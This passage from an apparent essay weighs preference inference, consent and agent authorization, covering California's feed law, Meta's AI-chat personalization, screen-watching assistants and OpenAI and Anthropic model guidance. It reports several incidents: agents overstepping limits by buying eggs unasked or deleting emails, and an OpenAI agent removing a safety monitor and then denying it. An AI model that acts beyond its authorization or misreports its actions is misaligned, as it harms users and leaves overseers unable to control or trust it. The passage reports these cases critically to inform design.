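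On August 5, 2026, Davila refused to block the provisions because the companies had not shown that their feeds were likely to count as expression. Each company described its message as roughly "we think you will find this interesting." Davila replied that the companies determine what is interesting by using an algorithm to predict what will keep the user engaged, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." Showing someone cat videos, for example, doesn't express the managers' opinion of cats.

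The companies answered that their employees design the systems and choose the goals, so the results reflect human judgment. Platforms also remove or demote content that breaks their rules. The Supreme Court treated this as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and the companies argued that they can't separate it from personalization. Davila thought they could because, in his account, the platforms first apply their rules to decide which videos are eligible, then use each person's data to rank those videos. SB 976 restricts only the use of personal data. He reasoned that a prediction that someone will finish a video doesn't express a moral judgment about content the way a rule against hate speech does.

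Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, objects to this distinction in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026). He asks why a decision should need moral weight to count as speech, and notes that the Supreme Court found in *Moody* that platforms apply their content standards in their main feeds. The Court expressly left open how to treat feeds that respond "solely" to users' behavior, and Calvert argues that real feeds combine content standards with responses to behavior. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026), law professors supporting the companies argue that the First Amendment protects judgments about whether individual messages fit together in a compilation.

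The companies also rely on young people's right to receive information. TikTok notes in its complaint that people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos to the app in 2025, far more than anyone could look through (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*). Meta told the court that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (MediaPost, 2026, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*). Davila answered that minors can still search for the same videos. The California Attorney General adds that they can follow or block sources and see posts in chronological order, and that the law restricts no content. But search is an incomplete substitute, because people can't search for something they don't know exists.

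California defends the law with evidence linking personalized feeds to negative self-image, poor sleep, anxiety and depression, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions*. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at a June hearing, the state described a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed. One case can't show how often feeds cause such harm. Davila did not have to decide whether the evidence justified the restrictions, because he had found that they restricted no protected expression. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with him about expression, the strength of the evidence will matter much more.

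Calling a feed a mirror also assumes that people's past behavior shows what interests them, and Milli and colleagues' test of Twitter's feed gives reason to doubt that. The study covered adults on one platform, so it does not show how well TikTok predicts what teenagers want. But it is relevant to Calvert's argument too, because he says the law keeps minors from content they want "if the companies' predictive models are accurate." The companies' two main arguments also conflict, because the more a feed depends on what its designers value, the stronger the claim that it is the company's speech and the weaker the claim that it gives young people what they want.

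Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional. Later in August he also refused to block them during the companies' appeal, finding that complying until then would not cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in early November, so California can enforce the provisions for now.

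### How New York's law compares

New York passed its Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in June 2024, a few months before California's SB 976. Both laws forbid personalized feeds for under-18s until a parent gives verifiable consent, and they define those feeds very similarly, with similar exceptions for express requests. Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect children from social media addiction* describes the New York law as letting parents block algorithmic suggestions, but the law blocks them by default.

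New York does not impose California's one-hour limit, but it requires parental consent to send notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Courts have blocked California's limits on notifications. New York also forbids platforms from making the rest of their service worse or more expensive because they lack permission to show a child a personalized feed. Otherwise, a platform could use such penalties to pressure families into consenting. The state's attorney general published draft rules on matters such as age checks in September 2025, and the law's main prohibitions take effect 180 days after the final rules are issued.

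Both laws let a parent decide, although the behavior and the preferences are the child's. This makes sense for a ten-year-old but is harder to defend for a 17-year-old, whose searches about sexuality or illness might be private from the parent too. Neither law requires parents to approve individual inferences, so a parent who agrees to the feed lets the platform learn from all the behavior the law would otherwise bar it from using.

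### Meta's use of conversations with its AI

On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI features to personalize the posts and ads they see on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. Meta (2025) announced the change in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* and said that more than a billion people used Meta AI every month. The change applied in most regions, but not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

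**Collection** is the easiest part to justify. A chatbot has to receive a message to answer it, and the person sends it deliberately. For voice conversations, Meta asks for permission to use the microphone, uses it only while the person is using a feature that needs it, and shows a light when the microphone is on.

Meta did not ask for comparable permission to infer preferences from what people said. Starting on October 7, about ten weeks before the change took effect, it notified users by email and in its apps. Someone who ignores a notice has not agreed to anything, and under the GDPR that silence could not count as consent. In the announcement, Meta also says that people can adjust what they see with existing feed and ad tools. Those tools change the results of an inference, but the announcement includes no mention of a setting that stops Meta from drawing inferences from the chats.

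Meta says that if a person chats with Meta AI about hiking, it may learn that they are interested in hiking, just as it would if they had posted a video about hiking or liked a page about it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because posting a video tells other people about an interest, while a question to a chatbot is often private and may concern somebody else. A person who asks for an easy trail because an elderly relative is visiting may have no interest in hiking boots. Someone who asks what a friend's test results mean reveals something about the friend that a like would not, and the friend may never have used Meta AI.

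Meta does set a limit on **use**. It says it does not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, political views and several other sensitive subjects to show ads. The stated exclusion covers only ads, so it does not rule out using a conversation about a friend's illness to recommend posts about that illness.

Meta also combines information only across accounts that a person has added to the same Accounts Center, its tool for managing several accounts. If someone has not added WhatsApp, their conversations with Meta AI there do not affect what they see on Instagram. This gives people some control, but linking accounts does not clearly give permission for this use of their conversations. A person who linked accounts years ago to manage logins in one place was not agreeing to let a question asked in WhatsApp shape their Instagram feed.

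In Nissenbaum's terms, a question that someone asked an assistant to get an answer now also goes to a recommender, under conditions that let Meta use it to sell attention. Meta defends this by saying that many people expect their interactions to make what they see more relevant. That may be true of likes and follows, which have shaped feeds for years. Meta would need to ask people what they expect of private conversations with an AI, preferably before the change, because hearing about it would partly shape their answers.

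### Do people understand what they agree to?

Asking for three permissions instead of one could make matters worse if people don't read the requests. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American internet user would need about 201 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. Even someone who read them all could not foresee every inference. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argued that people can't judge the risk of handing over each piece of data, because harmless pieces can reveal something sensitive once a company combines them.

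The design of a request also affects the answer. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) tested different consent notices on 40 people. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page of the notice raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the effect is what the choice formula would predict, because a click on "accept" is itself a choice among options. If refusing takes several more clicks, many people will accept just to reach the website, and their click is then little evidence that they want what they accepted.

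Some critics conclude that consent is a fiction and that governments should decide which inferences companies may draw. California moved in this direction in September 2026 with AB 1709, a law that bars platforms from offering personalized feeds and autoplay to under-16s. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported the law, says younger users may keep their accounts only without those features. Meta, Google and TikTok sued over this law too on November 4, according to *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* by EPIC, a privacy organization that supported California in the earlier case.

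Less drastic remedies make each click matter less. One is a default that protects people who never make a choice. If a platform draws no inferences from private chats until a user turns the feature on, someone who ignores the notice loses some personalization but keeps the conversation private. Companies dislike this default because few people may turn the feature on. But low uptake can also be evidence that people did not want it, especially if a random sample of users say so when asked.

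Purpose limits protect people who agree without reading by reducing the harm a careless click can do. The GDPR generally forbids companies from collecting data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. In *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limiting how long it keeps the data or which kinds it uses. It also held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow the company to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

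SB 976 also limits the effect of consent. A parent's consent lets a company show a child the feed, but it doesn't waive any claim the parent or child may have over harm to the child's mental health, and the company can't use the consent as a defense. The company therefore still has a reason to make the feed safe for children whose parents clicked "accept" without much thought.

Companies can also ask when they are about to use an inference, so the person can see what the question is about. After the conversation about hiking, Meta could ask whether to suggest hiking posts on Instagram, with options for yes, no and only for the next month. This is easier to answer than a general question about personalization, and the person planning a relative's visit could quickly give the right answer. A yes covers the inference and that one use of it, so Meta would have to ask again before using it to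 sell hiking boots. An agent also needs approval for the action itself before it spends someone's money.

A feed that draws hundreds of inferences a month can't ask about each one without exhausting people. It should ask only when an inference would move into a new context, such as from a chat to a feed, or serve a new purpose. On sensitive subjects, the question itself could expose the inference, so the system should not draw such inferences unless the person turns them on, for example by choosing the topic in the settings.

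A request should also explain what happens if the person changes their mind. Deleting a conversation about hiking may leave "likes hiking" in the person's profile, and the inference may also have influenced a model that ranks other people's feeds. The simplest way to honor a withdrawal is to store each inference with a record of the behavior it came from and the purpose the person agreed to. The system can then find and delete the inference, and anything derived from it, when the permission ends.

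## Reading intent in agents that observe and act

Some assistants already store each inference with the behavior behind it. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) describe a system that watches what a person does on a computer and writes down its conclusions as plain sentences. They call the collection a *general user model*, or GUM. A GUM can learn from anything on the screen, including messages, calendars and half-finished edits, whereas a music app learns about someone's taste in music.

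The system repeats four steps:

1. With the user's permission, small programs called observers collect screenshots, notifications and changes to files.
2. An AI model that can read both text and images turns these into *propositions*, which are statements about the user, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1.
3. The system looks up earlier propositions on related subjects.
4. The model revises the old and new propositions in light of each other.

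Suppose a friend's wedding invitation appears in a message. The model records that the user has an invitation, with a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation is on the screen. It also records that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of only 0.4, because nobody has mentioned one.

Each proposition also has a decay score, which estimates how long it will stay current. "Is a Ph.D. student" gets 1.0 because it lasts, while "is debugging a memory leak" gets 0.6. A score like this could have helped the person in the first section whose feed kept showing videos about a friend's illness, but only if the model had written "is reading about an illness this week" rather than "is interested in medicine". The screenshots support both propositions.

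Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses the propositions to decide what help to offer and whether to interrupt. Without being asked, it found the paper's first author a place to rent a suit within his budget after the wedding invitation arrived, and it wrote a plan for a participant's cross-country move.

### How accurate the propositions are

Shaikh and colleagues gave the system recent email from 18 people, who then judged the propositions it had inferred about them. On average, 76 percent were accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. The scores were also well *calibrated*, meaning the system tended to be confident when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. In a second study, five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days. The accuracy results held up, and two of the five asked to keep the assistant afterwards.

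The system's perfect record at the highest scores is less useful than it sounds, because those scores go to things it can practically read off the screen, such as the invitation. An assistant is most helpful when it guesses something the user hasn't said, such as the need for a suit, and those guesses get lower scores. Calibration still helps, because it lets the assistant treat these guesses as uncertain.

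A confidence score also applies only to the proposition it was assigned to. Even if someone is certainly going to a wedding, they may not want help with clothes, want to use this shop, or want the assistant to pay a deposit.

To protect privacy, the system audits information before recording it and tries to remove anything the user would not expect to end up in the model, a test based on Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. This judgment relies partly on the GUM itself, so the audit has the least information to use when the system is new. The friend who sent the invitation has no say, although their messages are on the screen too. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that privacy problems remain and that some propositions were too candid. A person may not enjoy reading that they are "struggling" with their own paper, even when the description is accurate.

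The design keeps all data on the user's device if the hardware is powerful enough. In practice, the researchers ran the model on secure servers because it had 70 billion parameters and few personal computers could run it.

### Learning from how people respond to suggestions

By November 2026, an assistant could watch its user with software running on a single desktop machine. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an assistant that uses a GUM for its long-term memory. Its Observer Agent looks at the screen every few seconds, writes a short note on what the user is doing and probably trying to do, and then decides whether to offer help. If so, a second agent does the work.

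The Observer Agent can run on one high-end consumer graphics card, so raw screenshots never have to leave the user's machine. But the second agent receives written summaries of the user's activity, and if a company ran that agent on its own servers, those summaries would leave the machine.

Coco's main advance is learning when to interrupt. It labels an interruption as correct if the user engages with the suggestion and as a mistake if the user rejects it. These two labels alone would teach the agent to keep quiet, because it could avoid rejection by never offering help. So Coco also checks its notes for times when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or turned to an AI for help, and it labels each of those silences as a mistake.

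This correction relies on a guess about what people want. Someone who retypes the same formula ten times may be bored and glad of a shortcut, or may be learning how the formula works. Shao and colleagues accept that such moments are possible opportunities, not confirmed preferences, and expect users' later responses to correct wrong guesses.

Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score for deciding when to help rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 combines the share of interruptions that were right with the share of useful moments the agent caught, and a perfect score is 1. That is a large improvement in a week, but an agent that scores 0.515 could still be wrong in about half its interruptions and miss about half the moments when help was wanted.

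Shao and colleagues also tested the method on a larger set of recordings, where F1 rose from between 0.12 and 0.19 to between 0.35 and 0.48. An AI model played the users in this test as four characters, one of whom wanted as much automation as possible and another of whom wanted help only when stuck. The right response to the same difficulty therefore depended on the character, which is realistic. However, the test still measures how well the method predicts what an AI model thinks such people would want.

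An ignored suggestion is neither engagement nor rejection. The user may have:

- not seen it, because they were in another window or away from the desk
- seen it and meant to come back to it
- wanted the help, but not at that moment
- already done the task on their phone
- disliked the suggestion but not enough to close it
- disliked being watched, and avoided touching anything the agent produced

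The method from the section on choice sets shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want or not want a certain kind of help, and that people who notice a suggestion respond as follows.

| Response | If they want the help | If they don't | Belief that they want it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Dismiss | 5% | 45% | 10% |
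| Ignore | 35% | 50% | 41% |

If the user notices only half of all suggestions, an ignored one lowers the agent's belief that the user wants the help only slightly, to 47 percent, because many would have gone unanswered anyway. A dismissal still lowers it to 10 percent, since the user must see a suggestion to dismiss it. After five ignored suggestions, the agent should still put the chance at 37 percent. If it counted all five as dismissals, it would put the chance at about 1 in 59,000 and might never offer again.

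Designers can reduce the ambiguity with little effort. The software can record whether the suggestion was visible and whether the user was typing or on a call at the time. It can also offer separate buttons for "not now" and "not this", since a user may dismiss a suggestion because of its timing or because they don't want that kind of help. Coco's labels concern timing, so an agent that learns from them could conclude that evenings are a bad time when the user dislikes having it write their emails.

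### Evidence that someone would like a result

Both systems estimate what a person would welcome, but an agent that acts also needs authorization. The robot that had seen the tidy shoes, for example, had no permission to reorganize the wardrobe. Anything a person does can be weak or strong evidence of what they would welcome, but an agent is authorized only when the person gives it permission. That permission has a scope, such as the kind of action allowed, the maximum amount and the end date. Better evidence can make the agent more confident, but it doesn't expand the agent's permission.

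The risk of errors is one reason to require an agent to have permission as well as confidence before it acts. Another is that the user's money and reputation are at stake. People also like to do some things themselves, such as choosing a present or answering a friend. And users who have given permission know what to expect and can check what the agent did afterwards, instead of having to keep watching an agent that acts on its own predictions.

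People hire human assistants partly so that they don't have to spell everything out, and a good assistant infers a great deal within the job the employer has agreed to. An agent also has to infer some things to be useful, and it can do so when filling in the details of a task the user has already authorized. If someone tells an agent to book a flight to Denver for under $300, for example, it has to infer which airport they prefer and how early they are willing to get up.

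A workable rule is that an agent may use inferred preferences to narrow its permissions but not to widen them. An agent that has learned its user hates overnight flights can leave them out without asking. If it has learned that the user often goes slightly over budget, it can mention a $320 flight that exceeds the budget, but it still can't book it.

Agents have made purchases that users did not ask for. In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, using the card stored in his grocery account. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying and said the safeguard had failed. Operator had good evidence that Fowler was interested in eggs, but he had asked it only to find them.

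A year later, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarize its earlier conversation to save space, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

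The agent's memory was the wrong place to keep that limit. If the email software had refused to delete anything without confirmation, what the agent remembered would not have mattered. Preferences can be stored in memory that the system summarizes and revises, but limits on authority should be in software that the agent can't rewrite.

### Flight searches and a free weekend

Suppose someone lets an agent read their browser and calendar. Over a week, they search three times for flights from Chicago to Denver. Their calendar is empty for the third weekend in January. No one has asked the agent to do anything.

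The person has almost certainly looked at these flights, but anything more the agent infers is a guess. The person may be checking prices for a sister, have already booked on a phone, or like imagining a trip to the mountains. The empty weekend is weak evidence too, because people often leave family plans out of their calendars.

A chain of guesses can be unlikely even when each guess seems reasonable. Suppose there's a 60 percent chance that the person is planning a trip of their own, a 50 percent chance that they would go that weekend if they are, and a 70 percent chance that the flight the agent has picked would suit them if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21 percent.

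| Step | What the agent may do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | Note that the person may be considering a Denver trip, and let the note expire in a few weeks | Permission to use browsing and calendar data for this purpose |
| Suggest | Say that fares for that weekend have dropped, and ask whether to look into it | A private screen and a reasonable moment |
| Prepare | Compare fares and draft an itinerary without sending anything | An interested reply, or earlier agreement to this kind of preparation |
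| Buy | Pay for one particular ticket | Approval of the flight, traveler, total price and refund terms, or a standing instruction that covers them |

At 21 percent, a suggestion is still worthwhile if it is easy to ignore. The agent should word it as a question about the trip, because "Your Denver weekend is coming up" would state a guess as a fact. That wording could also give away a surprise visit on a shared screen.

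Preparation is the step where an agent can most easily go too far without noticing. Comparing prices affects nobody else, but filling in the airline's form may send the person's name and date of birth to the airline, even if the agent never completes the booking. Asking a friend in Denver whether the weekend suits them tells the friend about a trip that may not exist. Both actions affect other people, and the agent should treat them that way, however minor they seem.

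A refundable ticket lowers the cost of a mistake, but the decision to buy it still belongs to the person. The agent also shouldn't announce that it will buy the ticket in an hour unless the person objects, because that treats silence as permission, and the person may not have read the message.

If the person says "book the 9:40 on Friday for $212", that approval covers that flight at that price. If the fare rises to $260 before the agent reaches the payment page, the agent needs to ask again. A standing instruction such as "book Denver whenever it's under $250 and I'm free" would cover the $212 ticket without further questions. But the agent would have to judge whether the person is free from an incomplete calendar, so it would be sensible to agree in advance on what counts as free.

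### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions as well as interpret specific instructions. This gives inference a bigger role, and a new subsection, "consider context carefully," sets limits on it, covering what a model may do with past conversations, stored memories, files and tool results.

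KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site, sets out the main points:

- The model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience.
- A request made in one situation does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
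- The model should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred.
- A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive to get wrong, the model should state its assumption or ask.

In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should stop and ask if the payee's bank details have changed. In another, a user who once told the model she was pregnant should not find the pregnancy mentioned in a draft to her colleagues.

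Elsewhere OpenAI addresses the gap between evidence and authorization almost directly. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with the user when it spots a new opportunity they might want, as the agent with the Denver flights has.

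According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask OpenAI's model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. The model may well guess correctly, but acting on the guess would still produce the flattery that users of GPT-4o saw in 2025.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in practice and calls many of its line edits improvements. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that so many reasons favor the same answer that the examples teach the model little about hard cases. The bill example supports his criticism, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and the agent should stop under almost any principle.

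A harder case would be an agent that has instructions to pay a monthly gym bill and sees the user searching for how to cancel a gym membership. The payee and amount haven't changed. An inferred preference can't override the instruction to pay, but the search makes the user's wishes unclear. If the bill is due in a week, the agent should ask. If it is due in an hour and the user is asleep, paying is probably right, because the instruction still stands and a late fee might be harder to undo than one more month at the gym. An example like this would show a model how to weigh the principles against each other, though people might reasonably disagree with the answer.

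Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved its guidance on controlling side effects to a lower level of authority, so users can now explicitly override it. The change may make little difference, since users could already permit most side effects by asking for them. But it does make an agent's caution about, say, emailing a friend in Denver a default rather than a fixed limit.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, approaches the same problem by describing what a helpful person would pay attention to. It separates a user's immediate desires (what they want from this exchange) from their final goals (the reasons behind the request). It also mentions background standards that a user would expect an answer to meet but wouldn't think to list, such as keeping to the programming language already in use.

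One of its examples has the same structure as the flight case. Someone asks Claude to fix a bug in a program. They presumably want the whole program to work, which is a reason for Claude to point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. Anthropic explains this as respect for people's autonomy, their right to decide matters within their own lives. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

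OpenAI and Anthropic end up close together on most requests. Mowshowitz sees a larger difference in their methods, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character. OpenAI's approach has a practical advantage in deciding which evidence may count, because testers can check whether an inferred preference overrode an explicit instruction much more easily than whether a model judged someone's deeper goals well. But a model has only its judgment to rely on in cases like the gym bill.

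Neither document shows how models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Under the Spec, models should also give complete and correct answers about how they used context, and KIberblick suggests that teams test this by asking a model why it personalized an answer. This test is weak because a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A better test is to compare answers to the same request with memory on and off, and to check an agent's account of its actions against a log it can't edit.

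### People who approve without reading

People often answer an agent's questions without considering them, contrary to what all of this assumes. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 percent of the permission requests they see. Anthropic built an automatic check for risky actions partly because people stop paying attention to these requests.

A user with a high approval rate may still be paying attention. If only one proposed action in fifty is bad, someone who reads every request carefully will approve 98 percent of them. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the bad actions users approve, which is what matters. A company could find out by asking users later about a sample of actions they had approved, or by adding requests that clearly exceed the user's instructions in a test where nothing real is at stake.

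Older research on phones and browsers gives more direct evidence. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17 percent of the Android users they studied paid attention to the list of permissions while installing an app. Just 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

The design of a warning makes a considerable difference, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 percent of Firefox's. The browsers also had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is strong evidence that people don't ignore every warning.

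Careless approval can undo the benefit of asking. In the earlier nonrefundable ticket example, the agent was right 80 percent of the time, and asking first was worth 38 on average, assuming the user would refuse a wrong ticket. If the user instead approves 80 percent of wrong tickets without reading, the value of asking falls to 40 − 0.8 × 190 − 2 = −114. If the user approves more than a fifth of wrong tickets, the agent should not offer to buy at all.

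As users gain experience with agents, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 percent with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. This way of supervising suits programming, where people can usually reverse a change to the code, but it suits sending email much less well because the email has gone by the time the user steps in.

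Asking fewer, better questions is the most promising remedy. An agent booking the Denver flight could ask for permission to open the airline's site, compare fares, choose a seat and fill in the form. By the time it asked about payment, the user would be clicking out of habit. The agent could instead do the harmless steps under a general permission and ask once before paying, showing the flight, the total price and the refund terms. If the fare or anything else has changed since the user last looked, the agent should show that first.

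A user who clicks "approve" out of habit authorizes an action but gives hardly any evidence of wanting the result. An agent that watches flight searches has the opposite problem, because it has evidence of what the user wants but no authorization to act. A system like Coco that counts acceptance as success could learn from careless approvals that its suggestions are excellent and make more of them, which would give the user even more to approve. An approval should therefore permit the action it describes, but count as evidence of a preference only if there is some reason to think the user read the request.

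## Restricting the behaviors a system may learn from

A system often does better learning nothing from an approval that someone clicked without reading. A designer can go further and impose a *channel restriction*, a rule that the system may not infer preferences from a whole *channel*, even an informative one. A channel is one source of preference signals, such as watch time, gaze or chat text. A channel restriction needs a good reason, because it makes the system ignore evidence that could help it serve people better.

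### The argument for using everything

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose a feed can show someone either another video about an illness or a neutral video. The illness video is worth +1 if the person wants it and −1 if not, and the neutral video is worth 0. The feed estimates a 40 percent chance that the person wants the illness video. Its expected value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the feed shows the neutral video.

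Now suppose the feed can check whether the person finished the last illness video. As in the earlier example, 73 percent of people who want more would finish it, as would 27 percent of people who don't. If the person finished it, which happens 45 percent of the time, the estimated probability that they want more rises to 64 percent, and another illness video is worth 0.29. If they skipped it, the probability falls to 20 percent, and the feed stays with the neutral video. Checking is therefore worth about 0.13 on average, compared with 0 for not checking.

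The general proof works the same way. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the feed can still do what it would have done without it, so its best choice after seeing it is at least as good. The average over all possible results is therefore at least as good, and it is better if some result would change the decision. On this argument, a designer who distrusts a signal should keep it and give it a low β.

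Philosophers dispute how widely the proof applies. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that its conclusion may be false, and that gathering evidence is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the proof does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that a probability is between 30 and 70 percent. Many designers have similarly imprecise beliefs when they try to choose β.

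Designers also face more ordinary problems. Their model of the user may be wrong, users may change their behavior once a system infers preferences from it, and people may have a right not to have their preferences inferred at all.

### Twenty signals with one cause

The example gave the feed the exact rate at which each kind of person finishes a video. Real feeds don't have exact rates, and a common error is to count the same evidence many times.

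Suppose a feed has twenty signals that someone wants more about an illness, including searches, clicks, pauses and return visits. Each is 1.2 times as likely if the person wants more as it is if the person doesn't. The feed starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. If it treats the signals as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each one:

1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.3, so the belief is 38.3 / 39.3, or 97 percent

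But one message from a friend about hospital tests may have caused all twenty signals. If they always occur together because they share that cause, nineteen of them add no evidence beyond the first. The odds should then be 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55 percent. If four independent causes had each produced five of the signals, the right probability would be 67 percent.

The error matters when the feed acts on it. Suppose the feed can send daily alerts about the illness, which are worth 1 to a user who wants them and −10 to one who doesn't. It should send them only if the estimated probability that the user wants them is above 91 percent. At 97 percent, it sends them, with an expected gain of 0.72. If the correct probability is 55 percent, the true expected result is a loss of 4. A feed that could use only one of the twenty signals would have avoided this loss because it would not have sent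 the alerts.

Discarding signals is a crude remedy, because if the twenty really were independent, limiting a feed to one of them would lower its estimate from a justified 97 percent to 55 percent. A designer who can survey users should first measure how the signals are correlated and correct the calculation. A restriction makes more sense when nobody can measure this well, or when a mistake would do serious harm. It also helps only if the system interprets the remaining signals better than the discarded ones.

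### When reading a behavior changes it

Good's proof assumes that deciding to observe evidence does not change the evidence. This assumption often fails when the evidence comes from people. In game theory, a player can do worse with more information if the other players know that the player has it, because they adjust their behavior.

Suppose a symptom search is worth 3 to someone, but they expect it to bring weeks of upsetting recommendations, which they value at −4. They don't search, so they get no answer and the platform gets no evidence. If the platform had promised never to use medical searches for recommendations, the person would have searched, and the platform would have lost nothing, because without the promise there would have been no search to learn from.

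A promise like this works only if people know about it and believe it. As the music-player experiment showed, people respond to what they believe about an algorithm, whether or not those beliefs are true. A restriction that a company applies without telling users may prevent some bad inferences, but it won't make anyone feel free to search.

### A claim not to be read

The last objection would remain even if the model were perfect and nobody changed their behavior. Good's calculation measures only how well the resulting decision turns out. Someone may object to a feed inferring that a friend is ill, even if the feed responds considerately and never reveals the inference.

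A designer can treat the objection as a harm to weigh against the benefits, like the harm of exposure discussed earlier. Good's proof then does not apply, because it assumes that using the evidence has no downside, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh the harm. People who regard the claim as a right reject this weighing. They think reading someone's diary to choose them a better birthday present is wrong even if the present is excellent. Some of the legal limits on profiling described earlier reflect the same idea.

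Which of these views a designer accepts affects how they should write the rule. If the objection to a sensitive inference can be weighed against its benefits, the rule might allow the inference in an emergency or when the benefit is large. If the person has a right against the inference, only that person can waive it.

### Five ways to restrict a system

Designers can restrict what a system learns from, where it processes the data, or what it gains from acting on them.

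| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn only from explicit feedback | Pauses, watch time and other incidental behavior | Ratings, settings, requests and survey answers | Most people give little explicit feedback |
| Exclude chosen items or sessions | Evidence from what the user picks out | The same behavior elsewhere | Users have to notice the problem and act |
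| Hide a signal from apps | Apps' access to the signal, such as gaze | Taps, scrolling and other activity in the app | Apps lose evidence they could use to help |
| Process data on the user's device | The company's access to raw data | The inference itself, and anything the device sends out | The device has to be powerful enough |
| Ignore effects on preferences in training | The system's incentive to change what users want | Every signal, and accidental changes to preferences | Designers have to estimate how preferences would have developed |

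Learning only from **explicit feedback** is the strictest of these restrictions. A feed built this way would never have treated two weeks of reading about an illness as evidence of a lasting interest in it. It would also have very little information about most of its users. Platforms can get more explicit feedback by asking for it. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Meta introduced the survey because watch time and likes had failed to capture what people want to see, and the company reported better matching and retention.

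The survey shows that explicit feedback can work at scale, but Meta combines it with behavioral signals. Meta also combines predictions from a survey about whether posts were "worth your time" with predictions about comments and conversations. A designer who wants a real restriction has to say whether it covers labels, inputs or both. If only survey answers may serve as labels, a model can still use watch time to predict those answers. That may be acceptable if the worry is that watch time is a misleading measure of success, but not if people object to being monitored.

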